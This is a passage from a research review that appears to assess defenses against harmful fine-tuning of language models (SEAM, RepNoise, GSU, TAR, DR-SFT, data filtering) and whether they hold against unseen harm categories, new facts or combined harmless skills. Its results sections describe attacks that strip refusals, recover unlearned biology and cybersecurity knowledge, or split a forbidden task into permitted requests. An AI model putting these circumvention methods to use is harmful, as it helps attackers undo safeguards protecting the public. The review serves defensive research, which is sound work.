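| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended, unseen categories | Harmfulness, SEAM, unseen categories | Harmfulness, SEAM, standard attack | Ability, SEAM, unseen categories | Ability, SEAM, standard attack |
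|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 2.6 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 47.7 | 42.7 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 33.7 | 25.8 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 26.6 |

From the second row on, SEAM kept harmfulness at or below 1.5 on categories missing from its construction data, while the undefended model's harmfulness rose to nearly 80. Wang and colleagues conclude that SEAM "remains effective" against unseen domains, which seems right for these learning rates.

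The weakest attack is the exception. The attack on unseen categories was weaker than the standard one against the undefended model, which scored 27.1 instead of 47.3, but it did more damage to the defended model, which scored 11.7 instead of 2.6. SEAM therefore prevented about 57% of the harm on unseen categories and 95% under the standard attack. Because the attacks differ, these percentages can't be combined into a transfer ratio, but they suggest that transfer was incomplete. Scores varied by less than one point between runs of the standard attack, and the study doesn't report the variation for the unseen categories.

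The model also counts as compromised under Wang and colleagues' own test, which requires harmfulness above 10 and general ability above 30. It scored 11.7 and 49.7. An attacker who trained gently on unseen categories would have a somewhat harmful model with its abilities intact.

The ability scores suggest that the trap carries over to unseen categories, although in most rows training on an unseen harm damaged the model less than training on a familiar one. At the highest learning rate, the model collapsed as completely on unseen categories as it did under the standard attack. At $1 \times 10^{-4}$ it kept 33.7 points of ability, compared with 25.8 under the standard attack, and at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ it kept 47.7, compared with 42.7. The smaller damage is what one would expect if the gradients from unseen harms only partly resemble those that SEAM had set against the benign ones. At $5 \times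 10^{-5}$, collapse probably explains little of the low harmfulness score, since the model lost only about three points of ability. In examples from a standard attack at this rate, the model was still writing fluent refusals.

Harmless training on sensitive subjects might also set off a trap that covers unseen harms. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and its ability stayed at 52.4, almost the same as the undefended model's 52.6. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Even harmful training with LoRA barely set off the trap, leaving ability at 47.7 or above in their main tests. Training all the weights on the same prompts would be a stricter check.

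SEAM's test has the same limits as the category test for RepNoise. The questions in the seven unseen categories come from the same source as those in the seven familiar ones, their answers have the same author, and the classifier was again trained on BeaverTails. RepNoise passed a similar test and then failed against HEx-PHI, so SEAM's result is not a good reason to expect SEAM to withstand it.

### Tests with new examples only

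Other studies use attack examples that the defender has not seen but that come from the same distribution as the construction data. Yi and colleagues say they did this for CTRAP, the defense that makes a model repeat one word after harmful training. They tested RepNoise, Booster, Vaccine and an unlearning method called NPO in the same way, and the original Booster study had also used this approach. These experiments test the lowest of the six levels of difference, and they show that a defense doesn't depend on having the attacker's exact examples.

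These easier tests are still useful because a defense that fails them has little protection that could transfer. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on up to 500 harmful examples for 20 passes and measured the share of responses that were harmful.

| Harmful examples | No special defense | RepNoise | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.0% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
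| 300 | 36.4% | 21.6% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 52.6% | 53.4% | 68.4% | 30.7% |

All three defenses worked against attacks with 100 examples. With 500, RepNoise and Booster were no better than ordinary safety training, and CTRAP had weakened too. In its original study, RepNoise withstood 10,000 BeaverTails examples, but the two studies used different training methods and settings, so neither refutes the other. Still, RepNoise's success on withheld categories is specific to one configuration. Under the conditions of Yi and colleagues, an attack with 500 examples from a new category would probably succeed too, but that would not show that the defense failed because the category was new.

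Chen and colleagues built SDD from all 14 of their harm categories. To test it on held-out categories, an evaluator would have to retrain the defense without some of them and then attack with the omitted ones. This would take less work for SDD than for RepNoise or SEAM, which also need harmful answers.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part defense for hosted fine-tuning. The provider first trains the model so that harmful examples produce very small gradients. Then, during the customer's fine-tuning, it gives less weight to examples that look harmful. The paper specifies that the customer's harmful data differs from the provider's, but this could mean new harm categories or just new questions.

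It is unclear whether either part transfers to new harm categories. In their analysis of the second stage, Nguyen and colleagues treat the gradients of the customer's harmful examples as negligible at the start and leave them out of the update. This is reasonable when those examples resemble the provider's own data. If the provider has only examples of violent crime and the customer's examples involve malware, they are assuming that the gradients are small for malware too, which a held-out test would have to establish. If the gradients aren't small, the weighting might still help because it relies on the model's existing safety training, but only if that training lets the model recognize malware requests as harmful.

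For defenses beyond text, too, resisting several attacks is different from transferring between them. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* presents CLAMP, which tries to make each step of harmful training smaller than the last. The method withstood long attacks on classifiers, generative models and autoregressive models, which produce their output piece by piece. Success in each setting shows that the method can be applied widely. Showing transfer would require, for example, an image model defended against one forbidden concept to also resist training on another that the defender never used.

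## Defenses against dangerous knowledge

Most of the attacks described so far made a model willing to give answers it could already produce. If an attacker instead wants facts that the model lacks, or that a developer has tried to remove, a defense has to block content its builders never saw. The experiments mostly support the expectation that defenses transfer less well in this case than between kinds of refusal.

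### Different facts about the same people

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test in the study that introduced GSU, which closes the gates through which a model would learn a forbidden subject. The test used facts about 20 invented authors from TOFU, about whom the models knew nothing. The researchers split the question-and-answer pairs about each author into two halves. The attacker always trained on the same half, while the defender used either that half or the other one, so the attack is identical in both cases, as the transfer ratio requires. However, the matched defense has an unusual advantage because its builder has the attacker's exact examples rather than similar ones.

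The forbidden score is extraction strength. For an answer of $L$ tokens, it is the length of the longest ending that the model predicts correctly, token by token, divided by $L$. Li and colleagues averaged it over the attacker's 200 training examples, so it measures how well the model memorized those facts. Their summary figure is the highest score during a ten-epoch attack, counting only checkpoints at which the model kept at least 90% of its original usefulness. The table gives this figure as a percentage for Llama-3.2-1B.

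| Defense | Same facts | Different facts | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.08 | 50.08 | – |
| NPO | 20.60 | 47.06 | 0.10 |
| NPO+SAM | 17.56 | 45.63 | 0.14 |
| ILU | 20.54 | 30.52 | 0.66 |
| GSU | 20.52 | 27.87 | 0.75 |
| RepNoise | 44.87 | 53.16 | −0.59 |

NPO makes the forbidden answers less likely than they were in the original model, and NPO+SAM is also designed to keep that result stable under small changes to the weights. Both worked well when the defender had the attacker's facts, but lost nearly all their effect when the defender had other facts about the same people. With those other facts, GSU kept about three quarters of its effect. ILU, which trains the model so that later fine-tuning disturbs the unlearning less, kept about two thirds, so approaches other than closing gates can also transfer.

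RepNoise prevented little harm even when built with the attacker's own facts, so its ratio is almost meaningless. It had blocked nearly all the harm from withheld BeaverTails categories. Success against attacks that mostly remove refusals is therefore poor evidence of success against attacks that teach facts, although differences in model and settings may explain part of the gap.

### A less favorable measure

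The summary figure makes some defenses look stronger than they are, because it excludes checkpoints where the model's usefulness has fallen below 90%. Defended models could already be down to 95% at release, so a small further loss was enough to exclude them. On Llama-3.2-3B, GSU's figure with different facts was 3.77, against 50.75 for the undefended model, which gives a ratio of 0.97. But after five epochs of the attack, the defended model's extraction score was 19.89, slightly above the undefended model's 19.41. The defended model had memorized the forbidden facts just as well, but it had lost enough general ability to be excluded, which is a real drawback for the attacker.

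The next table uses the score after five epochs, whatever the model's usefulness at that point.

| Model | Undefended | GSU, same facts | GSU, different facts | GSU transfer ratio | NPO transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.33 | 8.34 | 12.40 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.41 | 9.39 | 19.89 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.63 | 8.88 | 18.03 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.69 | 3.13 | 4.44 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
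| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.36 | 9.31 | 21.81 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.92 | 45.08 | 92.85 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

With the same facts, GSU cut the score by roughly half or more on every model. With different facts, it transferred reasonably well on two models, weakly on two and not at all on the other two. GSU still beat NPO on all six, but on Llama-3.2-1B the gap narrowed sharply, from 0.75 against 0.10 to 0.49 against 0.35.

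On Qwen3.5-9B, every method failed in the different-facts setting. After five epochs, all nine defended models scored between 92.85 and 93.40, slightly above the undefended one. Even with the same facts, the best defense only delayed the attack, since the highest score reached while the model stayed useful eventually passed 95 for every method. Model size may not explain these failures, because Li and colleagues set the attack's learning rate separately for each model and used ten times the rate for Qwen3.5-9B that they used for Qwen3.5-2B.

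The two highest ratios come from the two models that learned the least from the attack. On Qwen3.5-2B, the undefended model's score rose only from 6.02 to 6.87 over ten epochs. The GSU model gained more, rising from 3.38 to 5.38, but started lower. Neither model had seen the facts before the attack, so the starting scores presumably reflect answer endings that are easy to guess, and GSU made the model worse at guessing them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not show that GSU slows learning.

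Some evidence suggests that the choice of gates matters. Replacing the gates chosen from the defender's facts with random ones raised the average score over the first five epochs from 4.17 to 5.22, so choosing gates from one set of facts helped against another set. But the seal wore off quickly, with the attack undoing about 72% of the reduction in how strongly the selected gates respond to training.

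All these results are single runs with one random seed, so small differences between methods are weak evidence. The test is also mild, because the unseen facts concern the same 20 people as the seen facts and share their format and source. Li and colleagues say this split does not establish protection against facts about unseen authors. The test is at the lowest of the six levels, which covers new examples from one dataset. RepNoise and SEAM passed tests one level higher, but in those tests the harm came largely from lost refusals.

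### Hazardous biology from separate documents

Li and colleagues also tested GSU on knowledge a model already had. They started from Zephyr-7B, which answers 65% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and split a collection of about 24,500 biology papers in half. The defender used the first half to suppress the knowledge, and the attacker trained on the second half to bring it back. They did the same for cybersecurity, with 500 documents each for the defender and the attacker. The table gives accuracy after 125 attack steps, compared with 25% for guessing.

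| Defense | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.36 | 43.83 |
| NPO | 36.39 | 31.08 |
| RMU | 34.83 | 32.48 |
| RepNoise | 35.69 | 34.99 |
| GSU | 34.13 | 30.23 |

GSU kept biology accuracy within about nine points of guessing even though the attacker's documents differed from the defender's, which looks much better than the TOFU result. Several older methods also stayed within that range, including RMU, which steers the model's activations on hazardous text toward a random direction. GSU's lead over RMU is only 0.7 points, and sampling error alone is about 1.3 points on the 1,273-question biology test. The defender did not have the attacker's documents in any run, so a transfer ratio cannot be computed.

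Every defense passed, including ones that other researchers have broken, most likely because the attack was weak. Each step used 16 sequences of 512 tokens, so 125 steps come to about one million tokens. Most of the attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues ran for 500 steps of 64 sequences, 16 times as many sequences in total, and usually at five to ten times the learning rate. Those attacks raised the biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B defended with RMU from 31.2% to an average of 64.9%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. The two studies used different base models, but a result on Zephyr itself also suggests that the attack was too weak.

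### Hidden facts come back together

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether unlearning deletes facts or only makes a model stop giving them. They define removal in terms of what the weights reveal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

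$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the weights would have come out no differently, on average, if the answer had been the other one.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they estimated it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some does not help with the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
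3. Train the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model now answers the remaining questions, the answers must already have been in its weights, because the training could not have taught them. The researchers report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU. The attack used only 628 multiple-choice questions. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy of a Zephyr-7B model that RMU's developers had released. Li and colleagues used the same base model, and RMU appeared robust in their test.

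Deeb and Roger also attacked a RepNoise model that its authors had provided. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

These results mean that a held-out test of knowledge has to check whether training on some suppressed facts brings back others. A method that only hides facts creates something like a refusal, a general tendency not to answer on a subject. Training on any facts from that subject can weaken this tendency, so an attacker who has only some of the facts may recover all the rest, even if the defender suppressed every one. The shared mechanism that gave some hope for defending refusals therefore helps the attacker here.

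Results differed for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger trained the model on made-up birth dates and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. A model that had never seen the dates reached 31% by guessing, so very little can have come back. For the third method, RMU, the rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning tests on freshly taught facts may overstate robustness, and recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining. The warning applies less directly to GSU's TOFU test, where the forbidden facts were never in the model, but it is a reason not to treat success with invented authors as evidence about restoring real knowledge of pathogens.

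### Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

TAR, which simulates attacks during training, is the natural defense to check for transfer between dangerous subjects because Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to three of them. The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions, and the last two columns are averages over 24 to 26 attacks.

| Domain | No defense | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
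|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 |

TAR resisted attacks well in all three domains, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Each row is for a separate model, which faced attacks meant to restore knowledge of its own subject. The results therefore show that the same method works for three subjects, but not whether a model defended in biology resists training in cybersecurity.

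Even within a subject, the researchers tested transfer to new data only in biology, where they fine-tuned the model on hazardous text from a collection not used in its training. They report that TAR withstood this fine-tuning. They left out the corresponding attacks in chemistry and cybersecurity because they could not find held-out collections of similar quality.

No published experiment appears to have built a defense for one of these domains and attacked it with another, although the materials exist. Three defended models and three collections of attack data allow nine combinations, and Tamirisa and colleagues ran the three in which the subjects match. Li and colleagues could likewise have attacked their biology model with their cybersecurity documents. If the model already knew the cybersecurity answers, however, an evaluator could not tell whether the biology defense blocks learning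 them. The evaluator would first have to suppress the model's cybersecurity knowledge too, using an ordinary unlearning method that fine-tuning can reverse. TOFU-style invented facts about a second subject would make this step unnecessary.

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They ran this test to check that the model could still be trained, and it could. The result is discouraging for transfer, because a defense that leaves economics easy to learn may leave cybersecurity easy to learn too. The comparison is imperfect because text about exploits could resemble hazardous biology more than economics does, at least in how the model represents danger.

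The other result concerns attacks that cross subjects. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects of MMLU into ten groups with little information in common. They unlearned five groups, retrained the model on four of those and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy recovered almost as fully as in their other experiments. The subjects were harmless, but if a developer suppresses biology and cybersecurity in the same model, retraining it on cybersecurity texts might be enough to restore the biology knowledge.

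When TAR keeps an attacked model from recovering hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy on other subjects is also low afterwards. TAR therefore works partly as a self-destruction defense, though its designers did not intend this. If training on a second dangerous subject triggered the same loss of accuracy, the defense would cover that subject, but harmless training on nearby topics might trigger it too. Tamirisa and colleagues advise ordinary users to keep hazardous text out of their fine-tuning data for this reason.

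A version of TAR built to protect refusals did much worse than the version for dangerous knowledge. Its training simulated attacks using one collection of harmful conversations, and the test attacks used 541 examples from another. After those attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model after the same attacks. This is some evidence against the idea that refusals are easier to protect than facts. However, there was no matched control, so the change of dataset may not explain the poor result.

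### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Hidden facts can be recovered, so one appealing defense is to keep the model from ever learning them. A model that never saw a document revealing $Y$, directly or indirectly, automatically meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. An attacker then has to teach the model each fact, and teaching it some of them does not reveal the others.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had removed dangerous biology. Their filter works in two stages:

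1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 biology papers. Any document with at least two of these terms goes on to the next stage, and the rest, more than 90%, stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labeled, reads the flagged documents and removes the dangerous ones.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the terms had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with the post-training defenses the researchers tried. One of those defenses, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning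 did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

The attack was about 300 times as large as the one in GSU's biology test, which makes this some of the strongest evidence for any defense against dangerous knowledge. But it is an easy test of transfer, because the attack used the same papers that had supplied the filter's key terms. If the terms had missed a branch of biology, the model would have been trained on more of the background for it, and an attack there might need far fewer examples.

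The filter's protection does not seem to extend beyond biology. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, which include chemistry and computer security. They count this as a success, since a filter should not harm unrelated abilities, but it also means the filtered models probably know as much as before about attacking a web server. A developer worried about several domains has to filter each one. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering one domain substantially affects abilities in another, and they note that filtering niche scientific topics has not given durable protection. A filter may need to remove a whole field because a model can infer a small amount of missing knowledge from related material.

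Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports limits to filtering.

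The 2026 review notes that fine-tuning can partly recover abilities that filtering had excluded. It also describes a method for locking the weights of models trained on genomes. This made their knowledge of viruses harder to restore, but informed attackers recovered some of it by rewriting the weights in an equivalent form.

### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

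To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model trained without any filtering. The table shows how many tokens this took for the largest models.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.00 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
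| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to over 20 times at 1 billion. This is encouraging for transfer between sources, because the suppression used general web documents and the attack used research articles. But without a comparison attack using medical web text, we can't tell how much the change of source reduced the protection.

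Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and models trained with each method eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss. On medical test questions, the advantage over filtering single tokens also disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Each model was pretrained only once.

Filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens here but withstood 305 million in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting research articles by picking up their style and vocabulary without learning many facts, whereas it needs the facts to answer questions about biological threats. Medicine is also a broader subject than biological weapons, and much of it probably remains in documents that no filter would remove. The 20-fold advantage is therefore a comparison between methods on one measure, and a developer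 can't use it to estimate how many tokens an attacker would need to learn something dangerous.

Suppressing medical knowledge also had a small effect on biology, a neighboring subject. Before any attack, the largest suppressed model's loss on medical questions was 4.09 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its loss was 0.59 higher on biology questions, of which filtering alone accounted for 0.44, and 0.16 higher on general questions. A higher loss at release does not mean that the subject is harder to learn. In a variant that shared the optimizer's running statistics between ordinary training and suppression, the smallest model's loss rose by 11 on PubMed and by almost 26 on biology abstracts. The PubMed attack still needed about as many tokens as it did against the version with separate statistics, in which suppression had done far less damage. Glarou and Jaggi did not fine-tune any model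 on biology to test whether it resisted learning that subject too.

The more practical worry is that the classifier may miss part of the chosen subject, such as a medical specialty. Documents on that specialty would stay in the pretraining data, where the model would learn from them, and would be missing from the suppression set. Suppression could then offset that learning only if its effect spread from other specialties. Glarou and Jaggi raise this problem but do not test it. A direct test would leave one specialty out of both the filter and the suppression set, then compare how many tokens an attacker needs to learn it with how many they need to learn a specialty that the defense covered.

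## Harms that are new or composed of harmless parts

The experiments so far withheld material that an evaluator could name, such as privacy violation or half of a collection of biology papers, from the defense's construction data. It is harder to prepare for an attacker who trains on a harm that nobody had listed when the developer built the defense, or who teaches the model several permitted skills that do harm only in combination. Training data that looks harmless can also make a model behave harmfully. The table shows how directly researchers have tested learning-suppression defenses in each case.

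| Case | Direct tests | Adjacent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A category nobody had listed | None in the strict sense; attacks with categories absent from the construction data come closest | – |
| A harm composed of permitted skills | None appears to exist | Studies of undefended models combining facts and skills they learned separately |
| Harmful behavior from harmless-looking data | RepNoise and Security Vectors against obedience training; RepNoise against ordinary instructions; DR-SFT against mixed examples | Attacks on undefended models |

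### Categories missing from the defender's list

Evaluators can't attack with a category that nobody has thought of, so they have to simulate one. One way is to use the differences between published lists, since a defender who works from one list will miss harms that appear only on another. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with harmful answers in 19 categories, covers cybercrime, which BeaverTails lacks. But PKU-SafeRLHF has no category for political campaigning or tailored financial advice, which are both in HEx-PHI.

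An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, ran attacks that cross lists in this way, although they were not testing for unlisted categories. Their defense, DR-SFT, is for hosted fine-tuning. The provider keeps two fixed reference models, the original safe model and a copy made harmful by training on 2,500 unsafe PKU-SafeRLHF examples. For each token in the customer's data, let $p$ be the probability that the safe model gives it and $n$ the probability that the harmful copy gives it. With the settings of the main experiments, the loss function works out to multiplying the token's usual gradient by about

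$$w = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2p}{p+n}\right).$$

When the two models agree, $w = 1$ and the customer's model learns normally. When $p = 0.01$ and $n = 0.5$, $w$ is about 0.04 and the model learns almost nothing from that token.

DR-SFT's protection against a harm missing from its construction data depends on whether the harmful copy has become more likely to produce that harm. If it has not, $p$ and $n$ are about equal, and DR-SFT trains on examples of the harm as it would on ordinary data. An and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between $p$ and $n$ may be too weak for categories their data did not cover. They also found that DR-SFT mostly suppresses the opening tokens of harmful answers, so it probably preserves refusals better than it prevents the model from learning new facts.

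Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples made three undefended models comply with 88% to 95% of HEx-PHI requests. With DR-SFT, compliance was 1.8% to 3.9%. When the attacks used BeaverTails data, compliance was 63% to 65% without the defense and 9% to 17% with it. These results are encouraging because neither dataset was used to train the harmful copy.

These results are weaker evidence about unlisted categories. Political campaigning and financial advice make up 60 of the 330 HEx-PHI questions. Llama-2's 2.1% failure rate is about 7 questions, so even if every failure was in those two categories, the model still refused most of their questions after the attack. But it is unclear how many of the 100 attack examples came from those categories, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the model would resist an attack aimed at them.

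A proper held-out test would leave one harm category out of the harmful copy's training and then attack with that category. It would be quick, since training the copy took about a minute on four GPUs. An and colleagues varied only the number of training examples. Cutting them from 2,500 to 500 made little difference, but cutting them to 250 raised compliance on BeaverTails from 14.3% to 19.8%.

### Two permitted skills and one forbidden result

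Suppose a defender wants to stop a model from writing in a simple code that reverses each word and then replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. "Cat" becomes "tac" and then "ubd". Reversing the word is skill A, and replacing its letters is skill B. Both are harmless, so trainability requires that the defended model can still learn each of them.

An attacker can train a model on examples of reversal and examples of shifting, but never on the code that combines them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines trainability to cover any harmless dataset, and the two sets of examples are still harmless together. A defense that preserves trainability therefore lets the model learn both skills, and can only affect whether the model combines them.

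This is difficult for defenses that work with gradients. Let $L_C$ be the loss on the code, $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ the training gradients for the two skills. A small step of size $\eta$ on both skills changes $L_C$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_C, g_A\rangle - \eta\,\langle \nabla L_C, g_B\rangle + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\left(g_A^\top H g_A + g_B^\top H g_B\right) + \eta^2\, g_A^\top H g_B.$$

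Only the last term involves both skills, and it is second-order. To first order, training on both has the effect of training on A plus the effect of training on B. The same holds for the loss on general tasks, which SEAM is designed to raise during harmful training. If training on reversal alone and on shifting alone doesn't damage a model protected by SEAM, training on both won't damage it at first either. Booster also controls only a first-order effect.

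TAR could in principle do better because its simulated attacks run for 64 steps, long enough for the skills to interact. But its builder would have to know the forbidden combination in advance in order to train the simulated attacker on reversal and shifting and then score the result on the code.

Even if a defense perfectly blocks the model from combining the skills, the user can combine them by asking the model to reverse "cat" and then, in a new conversation, to shift "tac". The second request contains no sign of where "tac" came from. If the model reverses correctly with probability $a$ and shifts the reversed words correctly with probability $b$, the user gets the right code with probability at least $a + b - 1$. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for three models after training on both skills.

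| Model | Reversal | Shifting | Code in one request | Code in two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 95% | 80% | At least 90% |
| Defense acts on the combination | 95% | 95% | 10% | At least 90% |
| Defense blocks shifting | 95% | 5% | 5% | At most 5% |

Blocking the combination is still useful if the user doesn't know which steps are needed. Someone who has never heard of the code can't split the task into two requests. For a real harm, planning may be the hardest part, so losing the model's help with it would hinder a novice much more than an expert.

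*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests avoiding the creation of dangerous datasets by using toy domains that only simulate harm, and a task like this one would be suitable. The evaluator should first check that an undefended model trained on the two skills can write the code in response to one request, because otherwise a defended model's failure can't be attributed to the defense.

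### Whether models combine what they learned separately

The evidence here is indirect because it comes from harmless tasks and from models without a learning-suppression defense. It suggests how often an attack of this kind would work on an undefended model.

Whether a model can combine facts it learned separately depends heavily on whether it may write out its reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who is married to whom and where each spouse was born. They then asked where a person's spouse was born. For 450 groups of facts, the training data also included this combined question and its answer, while for the other 243 it included only the separate facts. On those 243, all four models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but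 reached good accuracy when they could reason step by step.

Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer immediately in easier conditions. It could combine two new facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also answered about 20% of questions that joined an invented fact to one learned in pretraining, such as who created a fictional person's favorite programming language. An attacker often needs only this kind of link between a new fact and the model's existing knowledge.

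The ability to combine facts without writing out the steps seems to grow with scale. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models were near random guessing on a two-step question about birth years. Only the models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. This limit offers a defender little protection, since an attacker can let the model write out the steps.

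Results for combining skills are more mixed. In the closest match to the toy code, *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) tested combinations of three string operations without training on any combined examples. Models trained on all the separate operations together solved 82% to 87% of the combined tasks, while models made by merging single-skill models solved 61% to 63%. On a writing task that required several skills at once, only 13% to 33% of answers earned full marks.

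In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters was less able to combine skills. They taught it to recall facts about invented people and to read new facts from a prompt, then asked questions that required both. After training on the separate skills, it answered 35% of the standard questions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on combined questions. On questions about a type of relationship missing from the question-and-answer training, the model trained on separate skills did better, scoring 24% compared with 18%.

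Fifty combined examples were enough to significantly improve the model that already had both skills. With 12,800, less than a tenth of the combined dataset, the model performed about as well as one trained on the full dataset.

Models still need training on combined tasks when they learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of showing the model what to write. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to insert and delete items in data structures. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on these sequences improved performance on them and generally maintained or improved performance on single operations. In the hardest task, which required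 merging several earlier results, models trained only on the parts were almost perfect on those parts but fell to near zero on larger combined problems.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar gap. All its models had first learned from three-step chains. Reinforcement learning on single steps then raised accuracy on unseen four-step chains by 10 points, to 14.8%, while reinforcement learning on three-step chains raised it by 37.8 points, to 42.6%.

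Models that practice combining some skills may become able to combine others they have only learned separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions but withheld their combinations, according to *Primitives and Paths* (2026). They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to combine functions. Yuan and colleagues report that this ability carried over to a different task in which the models had learned only the separate skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

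If that holds generally, harmless practice in combining skills could prepare a model for a harmful combination missing from its training data. However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement from reinforcement learning when the earlier training contained no combined problems, even though the model had all the separate skills. When the earlier training included two-part problems, reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts. The paper describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

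A defender should not rely on models failing to combine skills. Success ranges from chance to 87%, and it improves when models write out their reasoning and get a little practice combining skills. Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results probably understate what larger models can do.

### Blocking the joint context or giving up trainability

A defender might try to suppress the combination whenever one request involves both skills. In the toy task, the defender would use examples of the finished code as construction data and train the model to refuse or fail on requests for it. An attacker could respond by training on finished examples, and the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that a few would be enough. But those examples would be openly forbidden and of the same kind as the construction data, which is the case existing defenses handle best.

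This approach requires the defender to know the combination, and it doesn't stop someone from requesting the two parts separately. It may also reduce trainability. For example, a teacher who makes word puzzles could want to combine reversal and shifting in a slightly different way. Practice on combined tasks also tends to improve the separate skills, so suppressing combined tasks could weaken those skills, though nobody appears to have tested this.

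The alternative is to give up trainability, either for one ingredient of the harm or altogether. If a model can't write the code without shifting letters, it is enough to make shifting hard to learn. The best ingredient to block is one that the harm needs and that has few legitimate uses. Filtering a whole scientific field out of the pretraining data is a similar choice, but the model loses much more of its usefulness to people who work in that field.

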